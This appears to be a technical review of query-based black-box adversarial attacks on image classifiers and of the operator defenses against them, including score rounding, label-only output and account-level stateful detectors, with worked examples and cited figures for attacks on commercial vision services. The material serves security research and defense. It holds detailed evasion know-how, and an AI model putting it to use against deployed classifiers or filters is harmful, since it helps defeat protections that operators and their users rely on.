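# Defenses against query-based black-box attacks and the adaptive attacks that break them

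## How query attacks work and what a model's operator can change

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, often with a score for each possible label. Companies rent out classifiers over the internet. A customer of Google Cloud Vision or Clarifai sends in a photograph and gets labels back, while the network and its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the company's machines. Email providers run spam filters in much the same way.

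A slight, carefully chosen change to an input can make these classifiers label it wrongly. In a query attack, the attacker searches for such a change without seeing the weights, by sending the classifier many inputs and learning from the answers. The company running the classifier, its operator, can make the search harder by giving vaguer, noisy or misleading answers, by charging for queries or slowing them down, or by recording queries and checking them for signs of an attack. Researchers have proposed many such defenses, and others have broken a good number of them with attacks designed for the purpose.

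### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

For an input x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an altered input x′ that the classifier labels as something other than y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that still counts as slight, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The two usual norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance between x and x′. An ℓ2 limit lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change. A common setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

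Limiting the attacker by a norm is partly a convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this approach "highly limited" because someone trying to get malware past a filter doesn't care how many bytes change, as long as the program still does its damage. They keep it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under looser rules too.

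With white-box access the attacker has the weights and can compute directly which change hurts most. With black-box access the attacker can only send inputs and read answers, so a lot depends on what the answers contain. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, distinguish services that return a score for every class, services that return scores for the top few, and services that return the winning label alone. Score-based attacks use the numbers. Label-only attacks do without them and usually pay for it in queries. Oddly, the survey turned up only one attack designed for top-few scores, though that is what most commercial services return. (A transfer attack, computed on a substitute model, needs few or no queries to the target.)

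The attacker also has a query budget, which is sometimes a hard limit on queries and sometimes a limit on money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Clarifai's nudity detector. At the time, it cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would have cost about $2,400.

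Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security researchers assume that an attacker knows how a defense works, and they keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to black-box settings as well. They allow a defense to rely on noise drawn afresh for each query, but not on a fixed secret vector added to every output, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover the secret by subtraction. So the attacker here knows the defense's algorithm but not the weights or the fresh random draws, chooses each query based on earlier answers, and may have more than one account.

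### A search direction from scores alone

Attackers with scores usually track the margin:

L(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

The classifier is right while the margin L is positive. Once L drops below zero, the label changes and the attack has succeeded. The attacker therefore tries to lower L while staying within the perturbation budget. L falls fastest when the image is changed in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the list of rates at which L changes with each pixel.

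The obvious way to measure a gradient from outside is to nudge each pixel up and down and watch the margin. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values, so one gradient would cost 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a far cheaper method, natural evolution strategies (NES), which nudges every pixel at once in a random direction u and weights each direction by the answer it brought:

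gradient of L at x ≈ average over u of [ L(x + σu) · u ] / σ

Here σ is a small number that sets the size of the nudge, and the entries of u are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1. This works because, for small σ, the margin is nearly linear, so L(x + σu) ≈ L(x) + σ(g·u), where g is the true gradient. When the right side is multiplied by u and averaged, the first term vanishes because u averages to zero, and the second becomes σg because the entries of u are independent with variance 1. Dividing by σ gives g.

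An "image" of two pixels is enough to watch it happen. Suppose the margin at x is 0.30 and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (3, −1). With σ = 0.01, the attacker sends four probes:

| Direction u | Margin returned | Margin × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.32 | (0.32, 0.32) |
| (−1, −1) | 0.28 | (−0.28, −0.28) |
| (1, −1) | 0.34 | (0.34, −0.34) |
| (−1, 1) | 0.26 | (−0.26, 0.26) |

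The last column averages to (0.03, −0.01), and dividing by 0.01 gives the gradient, (3, −1). The attacker now lowers the first pixel and raises the second, each by 0.05, and the margin falls by 0.20 to 0.10. Four more probes and another such step bring the margin to −0.10, and the label flips. Each pixel has moved by 0.10, so the attack succeeds if ε = 0.10. If ε were 0.05, every attack would fail, because no point inside that smaller box has a margin below 0.10.

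The four directions come in opposite pairs, so they sum to zero. This matters because every answer includes the constant 0.30, which becomes 30 after division by σ, ten times the larger entry of the gradient. The constant cancels only if the directions sum to zero. Random directions seldom do, so Ilyas and colleagues send each one together with its opposite.

The example is easier than a real attack because its four probes cover both dimensions completely. On a real image, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, with σ = 0.001. By a rough calculation, an estimate built from 25 pairs in 268,203 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle is about 0.01). It still points slightly downhill, and a few hundred small steps are enough. Their targeted attack on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, succeeded for 99.2%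 of 1,000 images at ε = 0.05, with a median of 11,550 queries. The median rose to 49,624 when the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, and to 2.7 million when it returned only the top label.

### Random search

An attacker can also search without the gradient by repeatedly making a random change, querying the model, and keeping the change only if the margin fell. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.10, suppose the attacker starts by raising both pixels by 0.10, which gives a margin of 0.50. Flipping the second pixel's change to −0.10 raises the margin to 0.70, so the attacker undoes the flip. Flipping the first pixel's change instead lowers the margin to −0.10, and the attack succeeds on its third query. The attack used only the order of the margins, so a defense that distorted their values but preserved their order would not have slowed it.

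Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, Square Attack. Its ℓ∞ form first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel shifted by +ε or −ε at random. At every step it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, shifts the whole square to +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On an image 224 pixels wide, they start about 50 pixels across and reach their final size of about 3 pixels after 8,000 of the 10,000 allowed steps.

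The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layers slide a small window over the picture. For a given number of altered pixels, a square completely fills the most windows. On the network ResNet-50, an attack that scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, each with its own sign, took 401 queries on average. Uniformly coloured squares took 73, with a median of 11 and no failures on the images tested. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query because the opening stripes were often enough.

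These attacks are untargeted, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the 11,550 above. Suya and colleagues conclude that gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible change, and that gradient-free methods tend to do better when the budget is fixed, especially in ℓ∞. Square Attack is still a standard test after seven years. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran it against an undefended network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With only 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 99.4% of the images.

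### Why the queries resemble one another

NES and Square Attack both produce long runs of nearly identical images. With σ = 0.001, an NES probe typically differs from its centre by about a quarter of one brightness step per pixel. Consecutive Square Attack queries differ in a square or two, and since all of them lie within ε of the original, no two differ by more than 2ε at any pixel. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) say this happens because query attacks move in small steps and sample nearby images at each one to learn the local shape of the classifier's decisions. Their defense and its successors, called stateful detectors, look for such similar queries.

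The queries in an attack resemble one another because that makes the search efficient, but an attacker can give up some efficiency to hide the resemblance. The perturbation budget limits only the final input, so the attacker can gather information with inputs that look quite different, if those inputs still reveal something about the relevant region. Honest traffic can also look suspicious when it contains many similar inputs. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, which show the same corridor thousands of times.

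### What an operator can change without retraining

Retraining the model on adversarial examples makes it more robust, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) puts the accuracy loss on ImageNet at over 10%. This has led to interest in defenses that don't change the model's weights. The four probes in the table show what several of these defenses do.

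An operator can return less precise margins. If it rounds them to one decimal place, all four become 0.3, so the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker can respond by probing further from the input. At σ = 0.05 the true margins are 0.40, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, and rounding doesn't change them.

The operator can also add randomness to the input, inside the network or to the output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each returned margin causes an error of about 1 in each entry of the estimate, which is as large as the second entry. An attacker who sends every probe 100 times and averages the results cuts the error to 0.1, but needs 400 queries instead of 4.

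The operator can also return false margins. If it mirrors each margin around 0.30, returning 0.28 for 0.32 and so on, the estimate comes out as (−3, 1) and the attacker moves in the wrong direction. The label stays correct, so a customer who reads only labels notices nothing. Chen, Huang and colleagues, whose defense works on this principle, reverse the trend of the margin only within short intervals, because the scores must stay close to the real ones for honest users.

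Charging more per query or limiting the query rate makes answers more expensive or slower to collect without changing the information in each one. These measures multiply the effect of any others that force an attacker to make more queries. At Clarifai's 2018 rate, Ilyas and colleagues' median score-based attack would cost roughly $22, and their median label-only attack would cost nearly $6,500.

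Finally, an operator can store past queries and compare new ones with them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which a query store holds a compact record of past inputs and a detector compares each new input with the store. A match that is too close, called a collision, triggers an action, typically a refusal to answer or a ban on the account. This gives the defender an option besides altering the scores, which Chen, Huang and colleagues write is all a defender can do in the black-box setting. Their claim holds only for a defender who treats every query separately, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner based their case for stateful detection on dropping that assumption.

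None of these measures removes an adversarial example. An attacker who reaches the point with margin −0.10 by another route will still fool the classifier. Chen, Huang and colleagues say their own defense does not improve worst-case robustness.

### Measuring attacks and defenses

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce an adversarial example within both the perturbation budget and the query budget. It means little unless both budgets are given. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image, while Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000.

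Queries per success is the mean or median number of queries over successful attempts only, so it can mislead badly when many attempts fail. When Javeri and colleagues put their score-altering defense in front of the CIFAR-10 network, the success rate of ℓ∞ Square Attack fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. Average queries per success also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attack now succeeded only on easy images, which took very few queries. If each failed attempt used all 1,000 of its allowed queries, then counting those attempts raises the figures to about 120 queries per success without the defense and nearly 2,300 with it.

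For stateful detectors, another measure is the number of detections, or how many times the detector catches an attack before the attack succeeds. Chen, Carlini and Wagner use it to measure the attacker's effort, because in their scheme each detection closes the attacker's account and the attacker has to open another.

A detector's benefits have to be weighed against its false positive rate, the share of legitimate traffic it flags. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold so that 0.1% of the training images, streamed in random order, would trigger it. At that rate, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would flag a thousand of them. The rate in practice could differ, because real customers don't send images in random order. Some papers measure the rate per query and others per sequence of queries, so the two kinds of figures aren't directly comparable.

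Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. A defense can preserve it and still make the classifier's output less useful to customers. The defense of Javeri and colleagues never changes the top label, so it loses no accuracy. But on ImageNet, the total difference across all classes between the probabilities it returned and the model's real ones averaged 0.58, out of a possible 2. That would affect anyone who uses the confidence score to decide which cases a human should check.

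These numbers all depend on which attack the researchers ran. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. For example, an adaptive attacker can use averaging against noise or spread the probes against rounding. A published attack run with its default settings is not adaptive, however strong it is, because its designers tuned it on other defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider results against such attacks "of very limited utility".

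In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defenses they examined, though the designers of nearly all of them had tested with attacks they regarded as adaptive. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking what the new one required. Those defenses claimed white-box robustness, a harder standard than resistance to queries, but the same mistake is easy to make when testing against query attacks. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. A low attack success rate in a defense paper is therefore evidence about the attacks the designers thought of, and its value depends on how hard they tried to break their own defense.

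## Returning only labels, top classes or rounded scores

An operator can deprive a query attack of information by sending back fewer numbers. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes scores a photograph 0.6243 for cat, 0.2871 for fox and 0.0512 for dog, and splits the remaining 0.0374 among the other 997. The operator could return any of the following:

| Output | What the customer receives | What stays hidden |
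|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 numbers | Nothing |
| Rounded scores | cat 0.6, fox 0.3, dog 0.1, the rest 0.0 | Changes too small to alter a rounded value |
| Top two | cat 0.6243, fox 0.2871 | The scores of the other 998 classes |
| Label only | cat | Every score |

Some services already restrict their outputs this way, though not always as a defense. In 2018, Google Photos labeled users' pictures without giving scores, and Google Cloud Vision returned scores for at most ten labels per image. Language-model companies restrict token probabilities in a similar way. These restrictions need no retraining, add no running cost and never change the top label, but customers lose the information that is withheld.

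### What customers lose

Scores are most useful when they are calibrated, meaning that a classifier reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort test images into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.52% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so its scores were a decent guide. The network labelled 94.78% of the test images correctly, so a customer who gets only labels knows that about one in twenty is wrong, but not which ones a person should check.

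Rounding scores takes less information from customers than returning only labels. Rounding to one decimal place changes a score by at most 0.05, but it turns both 0.96 and 0.9999 into 1.0. If the classifier is calibrated, customers can then no longer tell images with a 4% chance of error from those with a 0.01% chance. Top-k output gives scores for only the k highest-scoring classes. It preserves the top class's confidence, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to add up many small scores, such as an ecologist who wants the total probability of any species of deer.

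Some operators can't hide scores at all. Javeri and colleagues designed their defense for classifiers that have to return them.

### Larger steps against rounding

Larger probes can get past rounding, as in the two-pixel example of the previous section. To see how large they need to be, suppose the operator rounds the margin to multiples of q. The attacker sends the probes x + σu and x − σu and computes

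[ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] / 2σ = g·u + (an error that grows as σ²)

where g is again the true gradient. The σ² error arises because the curvature of L changes between the two probes. Constant curvature would shift both margins equally and cancel in the subtraction. Each rounded margin is off by at most q/2, so rounding adds an error of at most q/2σ, which shrinks as σ grows. With q = 0.01, that is up to 5 at σ = 0.001 but only 0.1 at σ = 0.05. The attacker looks for a σ large enough to beat the rounding and small enough to keep the σ² error tolerable. There is usually room to look: Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 with ε = 0.05, so they could have made their probes fifty times larger before a typical pixel moved by as much as the perturbation budget.

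The attacker can also exploit the rounding thresholds. If the operator rounds to one decimal, the returned margin switches between 0.3 and 0.2 when the true margin crosses 0.25. Once the attacker moves the image to that point, even a tiny nudge determines which value is returned. Each probe then yields one bit, up or down, and an attacker can estimate a gradient from such bits, as HopSkipJump shows below. Label-only output is the extreme case, with a single threshold where the margin is zero.

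This is a calculation, not a measured result, and the attack is harder against a very confident network. If the true score is 0.9999 and the operator rounds to two decimals, the attacker sees 1.00 until the score falls below 0.995, which may require a large change to the image.

### Attacks on top-k output

Returning only the top k classes and their scores barely hinders an attacker who will accept any wrong label. While the classifier is correct, the margin the attacker needs to shrink is the highest score minus the second highest, and the output includes both when k is at least 2. When k = 1, the attacker can still try to lower the top score.

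A targeted attack is harder because the score the attacker wants to raise is usually missing from the list. If the photograph shows skiers and the target is "dog", the service returns no score for "dog", and small changes to the picture won't bring it into the top ten. Ilyas and colleagues instead started with a photograph of a dog, so that "dog" was already at the top of the list. The attacker then makes the picture look like the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list.

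Their algorithm limits how far any pixel can differ from the photograph of the skiers. The limit starts at 0.5 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The algorithm repeatedly lowers the limit a little and then uses NES to raise the target's score. If a step would remove the target from the list, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. If even a very small step fails, it raises the limit slightly and lowers it more slowly from then on. It stops when the limit reaches ε and the target is the top label. Given only the top label and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, compared with 99.2% when given all scores.

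Ilyas and colleagues then ran the attack against Google Cloud Vision, which returned lists of labels that varied in length, with scores that didn't add up to one. The labels came from a set of several thousand that Google had not published. At ε = 0.1, the altered picture still looked like skiers, but the service gave "dog" a score of 91%, "snow" 84% and "winter" 67%.

### Rebuilding a score from labels

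When the service returns only a label, the attacker can make a substitute score. Ilyas and colleagues submit many copies of the current image, each with small random noise added, and measure the share that come back with the target label. This share roughly tracks the hidden score, because an image deep inside the target label's region keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it. The attacker then runs the same algorithm as before with this share in place of the score.

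This takes many queries. Each substitute score requires 50, one for each copy of the image with noise of at most 0.001 per pixel. A gradient estimate uses 50 probes, so it needs 2,500 queries, compared with 50 for an attacker who sees scores. In the measured totals, losing the top score multiplied the median number of queries by 54, close to the 50-fold increase this calculation predicts. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

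### Walking along the decision boundary

At about the same time, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses labels directly. It is named after the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes from the correct one to one that counts as a success for the attacker.

The attack starts with an image that is far from the original and already gets a label the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack this image is random noise, and for a targeted one it is any picture of the target class. In each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and checks the label. If the label is still one the attacker wants, it moves the image slightly toward the original and checks again. It keeps only the changes that preserve such a label.

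The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half the random sideways moves should stay on the successful side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. The attack has converged when it can no longer move toward the original.

On ResNet-50, this took about 1.2 million queries per image. The resulting changes to the images were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks of the time. An attacker who only needs an image that looks right to a person can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

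Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They found adversarial examples for a handful of images in each service. These models were harder to fool than the usual ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

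The same work tests a case where scores carry almost no information. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defense, pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient nearly vanishes. It cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It did little against the Boundary Attack, because the decision boundary was still close to the original images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median squared size of the successful change rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042.

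### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards failed moves, while *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful ones. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a wrongly labelled image. It then repeatedly finds the boundary, estimates a direction there and takes a step.

It finds the boundary by binary search. For the ℓ2 version, picture the straight line from the original image, at 0, to the wrongly labelled one, at 1. The attack queries the midpoint. If the label there is wrong, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. If the boundary is at 0.30, the search begins like this:

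| Query | Position | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | correct | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

Every query halves the interval, so after n queries its width is 1/2ⁿ of the starting distance. Ten queries reduce it to about one thousandth and twenty to about one millionth. If the two images were 40 apart in ℓ2 distance, twenty queries would locate the boundary to within 0.00004. Defenses that add noise can disturb the search because it relies on every answer being true.

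The precision matters because labels say something about direction only at the boundary. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the margin was 0.30, and all four probes would have come back with the same label. Now suppose the attacker has reached a point where the margin is 0 and the gradient is still (3, −1). The attack scores each answer φ as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and averages φ × u over random directions u:

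estimated direction = average over u of [ φ(x + δu) · u ]

Here δ is the size of the probe. With the same four directions as before and δ = 0.01, the result is:

| Direction u | Hidden margin | Answer φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.02 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | −0.02 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | 0.04 | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −0.04 | +1 | (−1, 1) |

The average is (−1, 0). The margin falls fastest along (−3, 1), so the estimate is 18 degrees off, whereas full scores gave the exact direction. Probes at other angles would bring it closer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected direction approaches the true one as δ shrinks to zero. In practice δ can't be too small, because the binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, where very short probes would all get the same answer. Even at a sensible δ, one answer tends to be more common than the other, so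 the attack subtracts the average answer from each φ before multiplying. Ilyas and colleagues also sent their probes in opposite pairs to cancel a constant.

The attack then steps from the boundary in the estimated direction, further into the wrong-label region. In round t, it first tries a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by √t. In round 4, at a distance of 10, the first step is 5. If the label there is correct, the step was too long, so the attack halves it to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on until the label is wrong. The next round starts with a new binary search toward the original.

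Moving away from the boundary can help the attack find an image closer to the original. If the line from the original meets the boundary at a slant, a closer boundary point lies off to one side. The estimated direction is at right angles to the boundary, so stepping along it and then searching back toward the original moves the image toward that closer point. Progress stops when the line meets the boundary at a right angle, although an even closer point may exist elsewhere.

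Most of the queries go into the direction estimates, which use 100√t probes in round t. For an ImageNet picture, the recommended precision works out to 26 queries per binary search in ℓ2 and 35 in ℓ∞. A thousand queries therefore pay for about five rounds. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the result with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 network. The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance from the original:

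| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

At ε = 0.05, the untargeted HopSkipJump attack needed a little over 1,000 queries to succeed on half the images. The targeted attack still succeeded on fewer than half after 20,000 queries.

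### Label-only attacks in 2026

Later ℓ∞ attacks choose a sign for each pixel value instead of estimating gradients. The assumption is that a good adversarial change moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount r. One such attack, RayS, starts with all signs positive and flips them in blocks, large blocks first, keeping a flip if the label then changes at a smaller r. Measuring that r exactly takes a binary search for every promising flip. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these searches by testing two candidate sign patterns at the same r, which takes two queries. If only one of them changes the label, that one is better.

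*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly improves the starting point. The attack divides the picture into small square blocks and describes each as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth to fine, as JPEG compression does. Without using any queries, it measures how much each pattern varies across the picture, generates noise with the same mixture, and keeps only the signs. It does this because networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in photographs. This holds unevenly (for ResNet-50 the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels and near zero in brightness), but the starting points are still much better. On ResNet-50, the label changed at a median r of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's all-positive start, so for many pictures the search has little left to do.

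The search then flips whole runs of neighbouring pixel values that share a sign. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values but about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size. The attack uses its first 15 or so queries to choose the block size.

Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05. These are the success rates on ResNet-50:

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
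|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The HopSkipJump column looks too low. The attack's designers reported a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their pictures were within 0.05, compared with 21% here. Liu and colleagues say they tuned the number of probes per estimate for small query budgets, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing the new attack with the 2019 results is safer. By that comparison, the number of queries needed to fool ResNet-50 on half the pictures fell from a little over 1,000 to fewer than 50 in seven years.

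Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, using pictures from ImageNet and only the top label:

| Service | Success at ε = 0.05 | Median queries | Success at ε = 0.1 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% | 23 | 100% | 16 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 100% | 21 | 100% | 15 |
| Tencent | 75% | 23 | 97% | 17 |
| Baidu | 90% | 21 | 99% | 16 |

ADBA, the only other attack they tried on the services, succeeded on between 33% and 83% of pictures at ε = 0.05.

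These attacks were untargeted, so any change of the top label could count as a success, and commercial services have thousands of overlapping labels. Google's labels for the skiing photograph in 2018 included both "skiing" and "ski", and swapping them would be harmless. That may be why the services look easier to fool than ResNet-50, where 20 queries were enough for only 39.5% of pictures. Making Google Cloud Vision label skiers as a dog is a much more serious failure. Still, an attacker trying to get a picture past a filter with two or three labels needs only an untargeted attack, and having to make 20 queries wouldn't deter them.

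### How much hiding scores costs an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues made a fair comparison by running targeted attacks on the same network, Inception v3, with the same perturbation budget, ε = 0.05. Compared with returning all the scores, returning only the top one multiplied the median number of queries by 4.3, and returning only the label multiplied it by 234. The label-only figure reflects the methods of 2018, but in 2022 Chen, Huang and colleagues still described attacks as needing dozens of queries with scores and thousands without. They used this difference to argue that label-only attacks were a limited threat.

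For untargeted attacks, that argument no longer holds. With a limit of 5,000 queries, the attack of Liu and colleagues succeeded on every ResNet-50 picture, with a median of 39 queries and a mean of 180. Square Attack, which uses scores, also succeeded on every ResNet-50 picture in its designers' tests at the same ε of 0.05, with a median of 11 queries and a mean of 73. By these figures, an attacker without scores needs about three times as many queries, though the ratio is rough because the two experiments used different pictures. It also leaves out score-based attacks that use a substitute model, which *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of many black-box attacks, found to be the most efficient score-based attacks. Hiding scores might matter more against an attacker with a good substitute.

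Hiding scores probably still matters for targeted attacks. The images that a classifier gives one particular wrong label occupy a much narrower region than all the images it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues leave the targeted case to future work. An operator who mainly worries about one specific mistake, such as a face-recognition system identifying a stranger as the chief executive, benefits more from hiding scores than the operator of a spam filter does.

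The boundary doesn't move in either case, so every adversarial example for the old service still works on the new one, at the same distance from the original. Adversarial training does move the boundary. Against an ImageNet network trained that way, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 48.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05, and on 27% at ε = 0.03. Both rates are far below the 97.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50, although the adversarially trained network was a different one, a WideResNet-50.

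This also limits what an operator can gain by distorting scores instead of hiding them. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defense that randomly rescales the scores but preserves the label, and states that the defense is not effective against label-only attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues concede the same about theirs. An attacker can ignore the scores, so a defense that leaves the labels alone and treats each query separately cannot force the attacker to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs. An untargeted label-only attack on an ordinary ImageNet network now needs only a few dozen queries for a typical picture.

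## Account-level similarity detection (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019)

A defense that compares queries can also slow label-only attacks, because they send long runs of similar images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples, though an earlier system, PRADA, searched query histories for attempts to copy a model. Their detector stores each account's queries separately. When a new query is too similar to 50 stored ones, the operator cancels the account.

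The attacker can open another account and continue the attack, so the defense works only if opening an account takes money or effort. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assume it does, for instance because each account requires a valid credit card or phone number.

### How the detector compares images

The detector compares images using an encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into a code of 256 numbers and is meant to give similar-looking images similar codes. Comparing the pixels directly would be easy to defeat. Adding 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it only slightly but moves it 2.77 in ℓ2 distance (0.05 × √3,072), and small rotations or shifts can also move it far. The codes also take less space than the images and reveal less about the customer.

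The encoder learns from pairs of images. One pair consists of a training image and an altered copy of it, perhaps rotated, brightened or cropped, with codes e and e₊. The other consists of two different images, with codes e′ and e′₋. Training minimises the contrastive loss:

‖e − e₊‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e′ − e′₋‖²)

The first term pulls the codes of the altered copies together. The second pushes the codes of different images apart until the distance between them is √10, or about 3.16. If the codes of a dog image and its rotated copy are 1 apart, and those of a cat image and a ship image are 2 apart, the loss is 1² + (10 − 2²) = 7.

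For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest codes in the account's store and averages their distances. It flags the query if the average falls below a threshold, which Feng and colleagues give as 1.44. The operator then clears the store and cancels the account, at once or a random number of queries later, so the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban.

The choice of 50 neighbours is a compromise. A legitimate user's image may closely resemble one or two stored queries but seldom 50, so averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate. This gain levels off at about 50 neighbours. Beyond that, a larger number mainly gives the attacker more queries before the detector can act.

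At the chosen false positive rate of 0.1%, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would set off 50 false alarms. A customer classifying that many photographs would probably lose the account long before finishing. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate, which would require a lower threshold and make evasion easier.

### One detection for every 51 queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner first tested two unmodified label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, each with a random target label and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. To count detections, they had the detector clear its stored queries after each one, and the attack continued as if from a new account.

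| Attack | Success | Average queries | Average detections | Queries ÷ 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 289 |

The last two columns match because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can make its first comparison, so it can flag at most one query in 51. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) states this limit formally. Both attacks reached the limit, which means the detector caught every account at the first opportunity. Each account can still make about 50 similar queries before it is caught, so an attack that needs half as many queries will need half as many accounts.

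In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who prepared the attack on another model triggered far fewer detections. They tested the detector against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's classifier do a different job, such as sorting pictures of skin lesions, by surrounding each picture with a computed frame. Computing the frame entirely through queries took 43,680 queries and caused 805 detections. Computing it first on another model and using queries only to refine it took 4,680 queries and caused 78 detections. The reprogrammed classifier was about 79% accurate either way.

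These experiments used ImageNet classifiers, for which Zheng and colleagues had to train a new encoder. The encoder was correct about only 63% of image pairs, yet detections reached 94% of the maximum in the first case and 85% in the second. Even an inaccurate encoder can evidently recognise queries this similar, at least when the attacker doesn't disguise them.

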